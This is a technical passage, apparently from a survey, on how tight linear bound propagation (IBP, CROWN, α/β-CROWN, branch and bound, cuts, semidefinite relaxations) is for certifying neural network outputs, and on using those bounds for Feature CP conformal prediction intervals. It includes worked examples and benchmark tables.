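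s can easily exceed 4. A common initialisation for a ReLU layer with 64 inputs draws the weights with variance 2/64, which keeps the typical size of the signal constant from layer to layer. The absolute weights then add up to about 9, so the computed ranges can more than double at every layer and grow more than 3,000-fold over ten. The ranges usually grow more slowly in real networks, because many neurons have ranges well to one side of zero and add little or no error.

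Wider ranges also make more neurons unstable. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, warn that this cascade can occur even when an optimiser chooses the slopes. The optimiser may loosen a hidden range to improve the output bound temporarily, and the looser range then makes stable neurons unstable.

An experiment by Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, suggests how much of the final gap comes from the hidden ranges. They replaced the computed ranges with ranges estimated from random samples and changed nothing else in the method. The radius within which they could certify an image classifier's label was up to 3.62 times as large as with standard worst-case methods. The estimated ranges can miss rare values, so the new bounds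 hold only with high probability.

### Larger balls

If no ReLU's input is exactly zero at the centre, every neuron is stable on a small enough ball, so the network is linear there and CROWN is exact at any depth. As the radius grows, more neurons become unstable, and the gaps widen for those that are already unstable.

Suppose a neuron's input is 1 at the centre of the ball and can move by ρ in either direction. Its gap at zero is (ρ² − 1)/(2ρ) once ρ exceeds 1:

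| Half-width ρ | Gap at zero |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.88 |

Doubling ρ from 2 to 4 multiplies the gap by 2.5. In the first layer, ρ is proportional to the ball's radius, so the slack there grows faster than the radius. In later layers, ρ also includes the slack from earlier layers.

The share of unstable neurons can be far lower than the 95% that Lyu and colleagues found. Mao, Müller and colleagues cite about 1% for the networks and radii typically used in certification papers.

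### A limit that better slopes cannot remove

For each unstable neuron, CROWN uses one lower line, although both 0 and z are valid lower bounds. These two lines and the chord enclose the ReLU's graph in a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph over the neuron's range. A linear program can then find the smallest and largest outputs that all the triangles allow at once. If the hidden ranges are the same, no choice of slopes can give tighter bounds than this program, because each line αz lies on or below the two lower sides of the triangle.

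Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, proved that a large family of methods that relax each activation function separately cannot give a tighter bound than the best such relaxation. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. The family includes Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly, as well as methods that start from the dual optimisation problem.

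The function max(x₁, x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1, shows the barrier in a network with a single ReLU:

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 1, so the chord gives ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The upper bound on the output is then (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which reaches 1.5 at (1, 1), although the true maximum is 1. The excess of 0.5 is the gap between the chord and the ReLU at zero. Changing the slope of the lower line doesn't affect the upper bound, which doesn't use that line.

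Computing the same function with a different network does not always make the bounds exact. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) proves that no finite ReLU network for max(x₁, x₂) has exact triangle bounds on every box of inputs. For any convex piecewise linear function of one input, however, some ReLU network has exact triangle bounds.

This theorem rules out exact bounds, but not nearly exact ones. Baader and colleagues also cite an earlier result that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any chosen error, some ReLU network approximates the function and has IBP bounds within that error of the exact range. Networks with nearly exact bounds therefore exist for every regression problem with a continuous target, but they may be very large, and ordinary training does not favor them.

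Relaxing neurons jointly removes some of the gap. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier with a tighter relaxation of each neuron. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) show in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that relaxing a ReLU together with all the inputs to its layer gives the exact maximum of 1 in the example above.

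They also prove that joint relaxations are limited in how tight their bounds can be. In their example, the first layer has two ReLU outputs, u₁ and u₂, which can reach (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not the midpoint (1, 1). Any convex set that contains the first two points also contains the midpoint. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is 0 at (1, 1) but at least 1 at every reachable point. A method that relaxes one layer at a time therefore cannot prove a lower bound above 0, even if it treats all the neurons in a layer together.

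Multiplying the output weights by 1,000 turns this error of 1 into an error of 1,000, so the error can be arbitrarily large. The result also applies to methods that relax several layers jointly, as long as they cover only a fixed fraction of the network's depth. Computing exact bounds for every network requires more than a convex relaxation, such as splitting the problem into cases.

### Measured gaps

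These results concern worst-case networks. To test how much the barrier matters on trained networks, Salman and colleagues solved the full linear programs on a cluster of 1,000 machines, using more than 22 CPU-years. For ten images of handwritten digits per network, they compared the largest radius each method could certify with the smallest radius at which an attack changed the label. On normally and adversarially trained networks, the attack's radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified one. The linear programs did only slightly better than faster linear bounds, so better slopes could not have closed this gap.

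Part of that ratio may come from weak attacks, because the true limit lies somewhere between the two radii. A second experiment narrows this down with mixed-integer programming. It measures robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies after some permitted change. The table gives results for a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and a radius of 0.1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1:

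| Training | Ordinary error | True robust error | Upper bound, best single-neuron relaxation | Upper bound, cheap linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On attacked images | 3.3% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| On linear bounds | 4.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

The first network's true robust error is known only as a range, because the solver sometimes reached its one-hour limit. Even if the true error is at the top of that range, the best single-neuron relaxation overstates it by 27 percentage points. The second network was trained to minimise a loss computed from linear bounds, and the relaxation overstates its error by less than 3 points. The two networks have the same number of layers and neurons, so the difference comes from the weights that training produced.

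Mao, Müller and colleagues measured the effect of training on IBP directly, as a ratio of lengths. They trained a four-layer convolutional network on small colour photographs, allowing each pixel to change by 2 or 8 brightness levels out of 255:

| Training method | Accuracy, 2 levels | Tightness, 2 levels | Accuracy, 8 levels | Tightness, 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked images | 81.2% | 0.001 | 69.3% | 0.007 |
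| IBP on small parts of the box | 75.6% | 0.182 | 48.2% | 0.950 |
| IBP on the whole box | 63.0% | 0.803 | 42.2% | 0.977 |

A tightness of 0.001 means that IBP's interval is 1,000 times too long. IBP training removes nearly all of this slack but makes the network much less accurate. The measurements are for very small boxes, in which no neuron is unstable. CROWN would be exact on all six networks there, so the table shows only the looseness caused by the correlations that IBP discards, not how loose CROWN becomes on larger boxes.

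The same experiments also varied the networks' width and depth. Before training, tightness fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, as the theory for linear networks predicts. In networks of 3 to 13 layers trained with IBP, tightness fell quickly up to seven layers and then rose again. Certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers and dropped afterwards. Beyond that depth, keeping the bounds usable apparently required restricting the weights so much that the extra layers no longer helped. Widening the networks reduced tightness only gradually, and certified accuracy kept improving up to 16 times the standard width.

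According to *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022), the gap for linear relaxations generally grows with the number of layers. The paper compared certified lower bounds on a robustness margin with an upper bound from attacks at three depths. The linear program left a much larger gap than a semidefinite relaxation that used the same ranges for the hidden units.

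Recent figures for the output intervals themselves come from LeCates and Wu, who ran two implementations of α-CROWN, the version with optimised slopes, on problems from the 2025 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Luna is their own program, and the lengths are averages over outputs and test cases:

| Problem | Parameters | Inputs | Length, Luna | Length, auto_LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
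| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 863.7 | 879.3 |
| Approximating a controller | 203,000 | 4 | 43.4 | 48.4 |
| Condition-based maintenance | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 35.8 | 36.0 |
| Classifying photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The smallest network has the longest intervals, but its bounds are not necessarily the loosest, because the outputs have different scales, the input regions have different sizes, and LeCates and Wu do not report the exact ranges. Comparing the last two columns still reveals some slack. Both programs return sound bounds, up to rounding, so the exact range can never be longer than the shorter interval. On the controller problem, at least a tenth of auto_LiRPA's average length is therefore slack. This slack comes from the details of the optimisation, since both programs use the same relaxation and number of steps.

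### Why regression is more sensitive to slack

A classifier's label is safe if the correct class scores higher than every other class throughout the ball. In a small example from Mao, Müller and colleagues, the score of the wrong class minus that of the correct class is at most −0.3. Any upper bound below zero proves the label safe, so a bound of −0.01 is as useful as the exact maximum. IBP's bound of 0.6 is too loose to prove the label safe.

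Regression has no such threshold. A gap of 0.29 made no difference to the classifier in the example, but the same gap at each end of a 4-unit prediction interval makes the interval 14.5% longer. However, a loose regression bound still has some use, unlike IBP's 0.6, because the longer interval still has the required coverage.

This difference limits what we can infer about prediction sets from the published results. A verifier that certifies 95% of images may have large gaps on all of them if the classes are far enough apart. A user of prediction sets needs to know the length of the certified interval and, if possible, that of the exact interval or an inner approximation.

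### Networks with little slack

Shallow prediction heads avoid most of the growth with depth. With one hidden layer, the hidden ranges are exact and only one round of relaxation takes place. If the lower lines are parallel to the chords, the gap at each end of the output interval is at most

Σ |cⱼ| · (−lⱼuⱼ)/(uⱼ − lⱼ)

where the sum runs over the unstable neurons and cⱼ is the weight from neuron j to the output. This limit costs almost nothing to compute and tells the user how conservative the interval can be.

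For the two-neuron head, the gap is at most 2 × 0.9375 = 1.875 at each end. The actual gap is 0.1875, because the errors at the two neurons are not both large at the same point of the square. Parallel lines give the interval [−2.1875, 2.1875], which is shorter than both IBP's and CROWN's. Compounding begins with the second hidden layer, because its ranges depend on relaxed neurons.

A small ball helps keep the neurons stable at any depth, but calibration sets its feature radius Q, so the user cannot simply reduce it. A head that fits the data poorly generally needs a larger Q, which lengthens the exact interval and usually widens the relaxation gap too.

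Networks trained for tight bounds have small gaps between their certified and exact intervals even when they are fairly deep, but this training also reduces accuracy. A less accurate network has larger nonconformity scores, so its exact intervals are longer even before relaxation. If training shortens the gap by 1 unit but lengthens the exact interval by 2, the certified interval is 1 unit longer. Comparing certified lengths on held-out data at the same coverage shows which effect is larger.

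## Ways to tighten the bounds and what they cost

On the two-neuron head with its centre at (0.5, 0), CROWN returns [−2.75, 2.75] and IBP [−2.5, 2.5], while the exact range is [−2, 2]. More computation can shorten these intervals and, in this small example, make them exact.

### Optimising the slopes

CROWN sets the slope of each lower line by a fixed rule. α-CROWN instead treats the slopes as adjustable parameters and searches for the values that give the tightest final bound. In the example, the upper bound uses the chord for the first ReLU and a lower line αz₂ for the second:

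y ≤ 0.625z₁ + 0.9375 − αz₂
= (0.625 − α)v₁ + (0.625 + α)v₂ + 0.9375

The maximum of this function over the square is 2.5 − 0.5α if α is at most 0.625, and 1.25 + 1.5α otherwise. The best slope is therefore 0.625, which removes v₁ from the formula and gives an upper bound of 2.1875. The lower end is −2.1875 by symmetry. Fast-Lin's parallel lines also have this slope here, but in general the best slope differs between neurons and between the two ends of the interval.

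A real network has too many slopes for this calculation, so α-CROWN takes gradient steps:

1. Run the backward pass with the current slopes and compute the bound.
2. Compute the gradient of the bound with respect to every slope.
3. Move each slope a little in the direction that tightens the bound, and reset any slope that leaves the range from 0 to 1 to the nearer end.

Every set of slopes tried during the optimization gives a sound bound, so the user can stop after any number of steps and keep the best bound so far. Each step requires computing the bound and its gradient once. auto_LiRPA implements the method in Python, and Luna, by LeCates and Wu, implements it in C++.

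In the example, the linear program that uses the whole triangle around each ReLU also gives 2.1875, so better slopes cannot tighten the bound further. They can help more in deeper networks. *Fast and Complete* points out that the hidden ranges depend on the slopes of earlier layers, so the gradient steps can tighten those ranges as well, whereas a linear program has to take them as given. In the paper's experiments, α-CROWN eventually gave tighter bounds than a linear program built from CROWN's ranges, and it can run 10 to 100 times faster than a linear-programming solver.

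Marzari and colleagues give a rare direct comparison of output intervals with exact ones. For one image and a digit classifier with 1,024 neurons per layer, the exact intervals for the ten outputs average 2.28 in length, while α-CROWN's average 3.18, which is 39% longer.

### Splitting the problem into cases

Branch and bound splits a problem into pieces, bounds each piece, and splits further where the bounds are still loose. For a ReLU network, a natural way to split is by the sign of one unstable neuron's input. The neuron then outputs 0 in one half and its input in the other, so it needs no relaxation in either. The upper bound for the whole ball is the largest of the pieces' upper bounds.

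Splitting both neurons of the example gives four pieces:

| Piece | Output there | Maximum over the whole square | True maximum in the piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 | z₁ − z₂ = 2v₂ | 2 | 2 |
| z₁ ≥ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 | z₁ | 2.5 | 2 |
| z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ ≥ 0 | −z₂ | 1.5 | 0 |
| z₁ ≤ 0, z₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No relaxation remains in any piece, but the overall bound is 2.5, which is worse than the 2.1875 from before the split. The 2.5 comes from the second piece, whose formula reaches that value at the corner (1.5, 1). This corner lies outside the piece, because z₂ is 0.5 there and the piece requires z₂ ≤ 0. The bound computation replaced each ReLU correctly but did not enforce that condition.

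β-CROWN puts the condition back with a multiplier. Since z₂ ≤ 0 in this piece, −βz₂ cannot be negative for any β ≥ 0, and adding it to the output gives a valid upper bound:

y = z₁ ≤ z₁ − βz₂ = (1 − β)v₁ + (1 + β)v₂

The maximum over the square is 2.5 − 0.5β for β up to 1 and 0.5 + 1.5β for larger β. At β = 1 the bound is 2v₂ ≤ 2, which is exact. The same argument gives a lower bound of −2, so branch and bound recovers the exact range [−2, 2].

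Xu and colleagues proved that a search that ignores the split conditions may never reach a conclusive result, even after splitting every neuron, because it keeps bounding combinations of signs that no input can produce. They called a linear-programming solver when the search got stuck. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, β-CROWN avoids solving a linear program for each piece. It optimises the slopes and multipliers together by gradient steps, and a graphics card can process thousands of pieces at once.

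The speed of computing bounds matters more than the number of pieces. On the deepest of three image classifiers, Xu and colleagues compared their method with BaBSR, an earlier verifier that solves linear programs. BaBSR averaged 365 pieces and 2,855 seconds per problem and timed out on 54% of them. The new method used the same rule for choosing neurons and explored about four times as many pieces, but it averaged 82 seconds and timed out on 1.6%.

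Which neuron is split also has a large effect. In the example, splitting only the first neuron is enough for the upper end. If z₁ ≥ 0, then y ≤ z₁ − z₂ = 2v₂ ≤ 2, and if z₁ ≤ 0, then y ≤ 0. Splitting only the second neuron leaves the bound at 2.1875, because the slack comes from the chord on the first. For the lower end, the roles are reversed. BaBSR estimates how much splitting each neuron would tighten the bound and splits the one with the highest estimate. Even with good choices, k unstable neurons can require up to 2ᵏ pieces.

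A search can also split the input region itself, for example by halving the range of one feature. This works well with a few inputs, but computation time grows exponentially with their number. When the region is a Euclidean ball, splitting neurons has another advantage. The multipliers move the split conditions into the linear function, so the region remains a ball and the dual-norm formula still applies. Splitting the input would leave half a ball, which has no such simple formula.

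### Cutting planes and clipping

Branch and bound removes slack by considering each case separately. A cutting plane, or cut, removes it with an extra linear inequality that every real input satisfies but some points of the relaxation violate. The slack in the example comes from the point (1, 1), where the relaxation allows the first ReLU to be 2.1875 while the second is 0. This inequality rules that out:

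ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂) ≤ v₂ + 1

The cut holds everywhere in the square. If z₁ ≥ 0, the left side is at most z₁ − z₂ = 2v₂, which is at most v₂ + 1 because v₂ ≤ 1. If z₁ < 0, the left side is at most 0, and the right side is never negative. Since v₂ is at most 1, the cut gives y ≤ 2 without any split. Better slopes do not achieve this, but the cut does because it constrains both neurons jointly. The convex relaxation barrier does not rule out such joint constraints.

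Finding useful cuts is harder in a large network. BICCOS, an extension of β-CROWN, derives them from logical implications found during the search. For instance, if the search has ruled out a certain combination of signs, BICCOS can record this as a constraint and use it elsewhere. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the cuts tighten the bounds before any split and make the search shallower. The added work is finding the cuts and optimising a multiplier for each one used.

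Clip-and-Verify, published in 2025, uses linear constraints to shrink the region instead. In the piece with z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0, the condition z₂ ≤ 0 means v₁ ≤ v₂. Since v₂ is at most 1, v₁ is also at most 1. Clipping the range of v₁ from [−0.5, 1.5] to [−0.5, 1] lowers the upper bound on v₁ + v₂ from 2.5 to 2 without optimising a multiplier.

Clipping can also use the output bound. Suppose the aim is to prove y ≤ 2.1. The best linear upper function from α-CROWN is 1.25v₂ + 0.9375, which exceeds 2.1 only if v₂ > 0.93, so only that strip of the square still needs checking. There, z₁ is at least 0.43, so the first neuron is stable and y ≤ z₁ − z₂ = 2v₂ ≤ 2, which completes the proof without a split. Clip-and-Verify reduced the number of pieces in branch and bound by 96% in the best case. Clipping requires an extra pass over the constraints for each piece, which runs on the graphics card without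 an external solver.

### Semidefinite relaxations

Another way past the barrier is to relax the products of neuron values. A neuron's input z can be written as p − m, where p and m are non-negative and pm = 0. Then p is exactly ReLU(z), and the only difficult condition is pm = 0. LiRPA approximates this condition with straight lines. A semidefinite relaxation instead introduces a matrix with one entry for every product of two variables and requires it to be positive semidefinite, as any true matrix of products is. Because the matrix links all the neurons, it can express relations between them that a separate triangle for each neuron cannot.

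The doubly non-negative relaxation also requires every entry of the matrix to be non-negative, because p and m are non-negative. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) tested it on 100 ReLU networks in *(DNN)²*, and its bound matched the exact answer from mixed-integer programming in 95% of cases. The standard semidefinite relaxation left substantial gaps. In earlier work they cite, dropping the non-negativity condition produced relative errors of 10² to 10⁴.

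The number of entries in the matrix grows with the square of the number of neurons. Each iteration of a standard solver takes time that grows with the cube of the matrix's dimension. The new method assumes that the matrix has rank 2, so it needs only two numbers per variable. In the tests, its running time grew roughly linearly with network size.

This shortcut makes the problem non-convex, so the solver may stop at a local optimum. When minimising the output, a local optimum can lie above the relaxation's true minimum and may then not be a sound lower bound. The method therefore searches for a certificate that the solution is globally optimal. Without one, the solver's value is not good enough for a prediction set, even if it is usually close. α-CROWN doesn't need this certificate because each of its steps gives a sound bound.

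### Using several graphics cards

Splitting the work across graphics cards makes tight methods possible on networks too large for one card, though it does not tighten the relaxation itself. Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques from training large models and tested them on two cards.

Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the coefficient matrices of the backward pass between the cards. On a network with a hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, it cut peak memory per card from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. To limit communication, however, the implementation uses IBP to compute the ranges of hidden neurons inside the divided parts of the network. With one such part, the bounds agreed with CROWN's up to rounding. With two parts, the ends of the output intervals differed from CROWN's by about 2.5 to 5.6, and with three, by more than 700. All the bounds remained sound, but those with three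 parts would be useless as prediction intervals.

Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the stored weights and reassembles each layer's matrix just before use. The arithmetic is unchanged, so the bounds are bitwise identical. Sharding reduced peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks. During branch and bound with α-CROWN, the slopes took more memory than the weights, and neither technique was designed to divide the slopes. A prediction head with a few hundred neurons fits easily on one GPU and needs neither technique.

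### From yes-or-no answers to an interval

Most verifiers check a yes-or-no property, such as whether the output stays below 10 for every point in the ball. Computing a prediction set, however, requires its endpoints. One way to get them is to bound the output directly, once from above and once from below.

For the upper end, branch and bound keeps a list of pieces with an upper bound for each, and always splits the piece with the largest bound. It also records the largest network output at any point tried so far. A piece whose bound is below this recorded output cannot contain the maximum, so the search can discard it. The true maximum always lies between the recorded output and the largest remaining bound. The largest remaining bound is therefore a sound upper end whether the user stops because the two values are close enough or because time runs out.

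This is a general problem in global optimisation. *GEAR* (2026) addresses it for continuous nonlinear problems with bounded variables, using linear bound propagation on graphics cards.

Bisection can find an endpoint even with a verifier that returns only yes or no. Suppose α-CROWN gives an upper bound of 2.1875 for the two-neuron head, and sampling finds an output of 1.8.

1. Test the midpoint, about 1.994. The verifier returns a counterexample, such as the point (1, 1), where the output is 2. The maximum is now known to lie between 2 and 2.1875.
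2. Test the new midpoint, about 2.094. The verifier proves that no output exceeds it, so 2.094 becomes the new upper end.
3. Continue until the remaining gap is small enough.

Each conclusive answer at least halves the gap, so six such answers reduce it from the original 0.3875 to below 0.01. If the verifier times out, that threshold remains undecided and the last proved one still holds. Queries usually get harder as the threshold approaches the true maximum, because fewer pieces fall below the threshold by a wide enough margin. Direct bounding avoids restarting the search for each threshold, but bisection works with any verifier, including one that clips away regions already below the threshold.

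Stopping early makes the intervals longer but does not reduce coverage, even if the stopping time depends on the test input. A user could therefore limit every prediction to one second and accept longer intervals for the difficult ones.

### Estimating hidden ranges by sampling

The methods described so far, if correctly implemented, always return an interval that contains the whole exact set. PT-LiRPA, the sampling method from Marzari and colleagues, is not certain to do so, because it bases each hidden neuron's range on the smallest and largest inputs to that neuron among the samples. On the ten outputs for which α-CROWN's intervals were 39% longer than the exact ones, PT-LiRPA's were 16% longer, and all ten still contained the exact intervals. Estimating the ranges from 350,000 samples took at most a few milliseconds.

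Sampling alone gives little information about the extremes. If n points are drawn uniformly from the ball, then with probability 1 − Rⁿ the output exceeds the largest sampled value on at most a fraction 1 − R of the ball. With 4,603 samples, a user can be 99% confident that the output exceeds the sampled maximum on no more than 0.1% of the ball. This is not enough for a prediction set, because the conformal argument guarantees only that the relevant feature vector lies in the ball with the stated probability. The vector may not be uniformly distributed there, so it could fall in that 0.1% much more often than one time in a thousand.

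Marzari and colleagues' stronger result covers the whole ball. It extends each end of a sampled range by a correction based on the gap between the two most extreme samples and on an estimate of how quickly the values thin out near the end. Each neuron's range then fails with probability at most 2p, where p is a number the user chooses. For m neurons, the probability that any range fails is at most

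δ = 2mp

If all the ranges are valid, both ends of the output interval are sound, so δ covers the two ends together.

This failure probability adds to the conformal error. Let α again be the conformal error rate and not a slope. The final interval can miss the true output only if the exact set misses it or the interval fails to contain the exact set. Hence

P(miss) ≤ P(exact set misses the output) + P(interval does not contain the exact set) ≤ α + δ

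With α = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, coverage is at least 89%, even if the two events are dependent. To restore 90%, the user can calibrate with α = 0.09, which raises the minimum number of calibration scores from nine to eleven and makes the ball slightly larger. If branch and bound estimates new ranges in every piece, the pieces' failure probabilities also add up.

Making δ small is difficult. When Marzari and colleagues measured the size of the corrections, they set p to 0.01. For a layer of 1,024 neurons, 2mp is then about 20, so the formula gives no guarantee. Reducing δ to 0.01 requires a p of about five in a million. For small p, the correction grows roughly in proportion to 1/p, so with the same samples it would be about 2,000 times as large. More samples shrink the gap between the two most extreme values, but the theory gives no way to know in advance how many are enough.

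The correction also relies on a large-sample limit theorem, which assumes that the tail of the values has a certain shape and does not apply directly to ReLU networks. Split conformal prediction needs no such assumptions, so adding PT-LiRPA lowers the level of the guarantee and also makes it depend on them. The first hidden layer, at least, should keep its exact ranges from the dual-norm formula, since sampling can only make them too narrow.

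### What verifiers can solve now

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition tests these methods every year on shared problems and equal-cost hardware. In Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines α-CROWN, β-CROWN, branch and bound and cuts. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track, about 94%. These results cover several regression networks as well as image classifiers:

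| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining life of aircraft parts (regression) | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 100% |
| Database and video-streaming predictions (regression) | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 100% |
| Power-grid settings (regression) | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 98.6% |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | 100% |
| Photographs, residual networks, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 80% |
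| Photographs, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 61.5% |
| Photographs, VGG-16 | 138 million | about 150,000 | 100% |

Difficulty depends on more than network size. The transformers have the fewest parameters of the image models but the lowest share of solved problems, because attention layers add products and other nonlinearities. The VGG-16 test had only 18 problems, some of which changed a single pixel. Training also affects difficulty. On a set of image classifiers trained for certification and chosen to include hard cases, α,β-CROWN solved 63% of the problems.

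SuperSimple, an intentionally minimal entry, searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without splitting. It proved 544 properties, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. It solved 25% of the power-grid problems and 13% of the database and video-streaming problems. Branch and bound can evidently prove much tighter limits for regression networks of this kind than optimised slopes alone.

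In the competition, Ladner and colleagues also recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the test's designers had removed most inputs with known counterexamples, so the test may not expose false proofs. Running a second verifier or searching for outputs outside the interval is an easy way to check for such errors.

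In a competition problem, the verifier has to check one threshold within a time limit, often a minute or two. Computing an endpoint of the interval takes more work, because the search must continue until the bound is close to the true extreme. But a prediction head with a few hundred neurons is far smaller than most of the regression networks in the table. For such a head, α-CROWN gives a reasonable first interval, and branch and bound can shorten it in the remaining time.

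## From a ball of features to an output interval

Teng and colleagues use LiRPA only in the last step of Feature CP, to turn the ball of radius Q around a new input's features into an output interval. The earlier steps determine Q and whether the interval has the intended coverage.

### How Feature CP works

Write h for the layers before the head g, so that f(x) = g(h(x)). Suppose an input x has features v̂ = h(x) and true output y. A surrogate feature is any vector v with g(v) = y, meaning features from which the head would have produced the right answer. One output usually has many surrogate features, because the head maps dozens of numbers to one. The nonconformity score is the distance from v̂ to the nearest of them:

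s(x, y) = inf { ‖v − v̂‖ : g(v) = y }

The score is 0 if the prediction equals y. It is infinite if the head can't produce y from any features, for example when the head computes |v| and y is negative.

Finding the nearest surrogate feature is a hard optimisation problem, so Teng and colleagues use gradient descent. The search starts at v̂, and each step moves the current point u in the direction that most quickly reduces the squared error (g(u) − y)². After a chosen number of steps, the distance ‖u − v̂‖ is the score. If u is then an exact surrogate feature, this distance is at least the infimum, because the nearest surrogate feature can't be further away than the one found.

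The whole procedure has four steps:

1. Train f on the training part of the data and choose the layer at which to split it.
2. For each of the n calibration points, search from its features towards its true output and record the distance.
3. Apply the rank rule of split conformal prediction to these distances to get the feature radius Q.
4. For a new input, compute the features v̂ and bound the head's output on the ball of radius Q around them.

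Teng and colleagues call step 4 Band Estimation. They also describe Band Detection, which checks whether one candidate output belongs to the prediction set. It runs the same search from v̂ towards the candidate and accepts it if the distance is at most Q. Band Detection needs no bounds on the head, but finding the whole set this way would take a separate search for every candidate.

The two-neuron head from the earlier sections illustrates the search. Its output at v̂ = (0.5, 0) is 0, and we assume the true output is 1. Both ReLUs are active near v̂, so g(v) = 2v₂, and the nearest surrogate features have v₂ = 0.5. The exact score in the maximum norm is therefore 0.5. With a step size of 0.05, each step removes 40% of the remaining error. After five steps the search reaches (0.5, 0.461), where the output is 0.078 too low, and after ten it reaches (0.5, 0.497), where the output is 0.006 too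 low.

The search can also overestimate a score. For a head 3v₁ + 4v₂ whose output has to rise by 1, gradient descent moves the features by (0.12, 0.16), a distance of 0.16 in the maximum norm. Moving both features by 1/7 also raises the output by 1, at a distance of about 0.143. For a linear head, the gradient direction is the shortest path in the Euclidean norm, so the search finds the exact score in that norm.

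### Why the intervals differ in length

A ball of fixed radius produces a longer output interval where the head is steeper. Teng and colleagues illustrate this with five samples, whose intervals average 4.0 in length with the plain method and 3.1 with Feature CP.

A similar example with five calibration buildings shows the arithmetic. Suppose the head is linear near each building's features, with the slope given in the table. The slope is the most that the output can change per unit of feature distance, so a building's feature score is its residual divided by its slope. With a target of 80%, the rank is ⌈6 × 0.8⌉ = 5, so both methods use their largest score. The plain margin is q = 3.0 and the feature radius is Q = 1.5. The last two columns give the intervals for new buildings with the same slopes:

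| Building | Slope | Residual | Feature score | Plain length | Feature CP length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| D | 1.5 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| E | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Feature CP's intervals have an average length of 3.6, compared with 6.0 for the plain method. They are shorter because the head is steep for the buildings with large residuals.

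If the same five residuals occur in the opposite order, building A has a residual of 3.0 and a slope of 0.5. Its feature score is then 6.0, which becomes the new Q. The interval lengths range from 6 to 24 and average 14.4, while the plain length is still 6.0. Ordinary training does not guarantee that the head is steep where the errors are large, so whether Feature CP helps depends on the network and the data.

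Teng and colleagues prove that the lengths must vary if the head's gradient varies enough between inputs. The variance of the half-lengths is at least Q² times the variance of the gradient's size, minus a correction that grows with Q and with the head's curvature. But varying lengths are not necessarily shorter on average. In the second version of the example, the lengths vary more than in the first, and the average length is four times as large.

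If the head is a single linear layer, its slope is the same everywhere, so every exact score is the residual divided by the same constant. The ball's image extends Q times that constant, which equals q, on either side of the prediction, so Feature CP returns exactly the plain interval.

### What the coverage guarantee requires

Teng and colleagues prove that Feature CP has coverage of at least 1 − α if the calibration points and the new point are exchangeable. The search for each point uses only that point and the trained network, so the computed scores are also exchangeable if the step size and number of steps are fixed. The new point's score is therefore at most Q with probability at least 1 − α, however badly the search works. The proof also has to show that the true output is in the interval whenever the score is at most Q.

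If the search ends exactly on a surrogate feature u, then u lies in the ball and g(u) = y, so y is in the image of the ball and therefore in the LiRPA interval. This argument doesn't use the infimum, so it still holds if the score is an overestimate. Overestimated scores only make Q larger and the intervals longer.

With an exact search, every output that Band Detection accepts is in the image of the ball, and the whole image is in the LiRPA interval. All three sets have at least 90% coverage when α is 0.1. Inner approximations normally lack this guarantee, but the set that Band Detection accepts has it because calibration used the same search.

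In practice, the search stops with g(u) close to y but not equal to it. After five steps in the two-neuron example, the score is 0.461, and the image of the ball with that radius is [−0.922, 0.922], which doesn't contain the true output of 1. If Q were 0.461, this point would count as covered even though its output is outside the image.

Teng and colleagues report residuals below 1%, or less than 0.07 gigawatt-hours for a building that uses 7. If the LiRPA interval extends past the exact image by more than that at each end, it contains the true output even if the exact image does not. But coverage then depends on the bounds being loose, and tightening them by branch and bound could remove it.

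One way to repair the proof is to fix a tolerance ρ before calibration. Any point whose search ends with a residual above ρ gets an infinite score, and the final interval extends ρ further at each end. If Q is finite, a score of at most Q then guarantees that the true output is in the extended interval.

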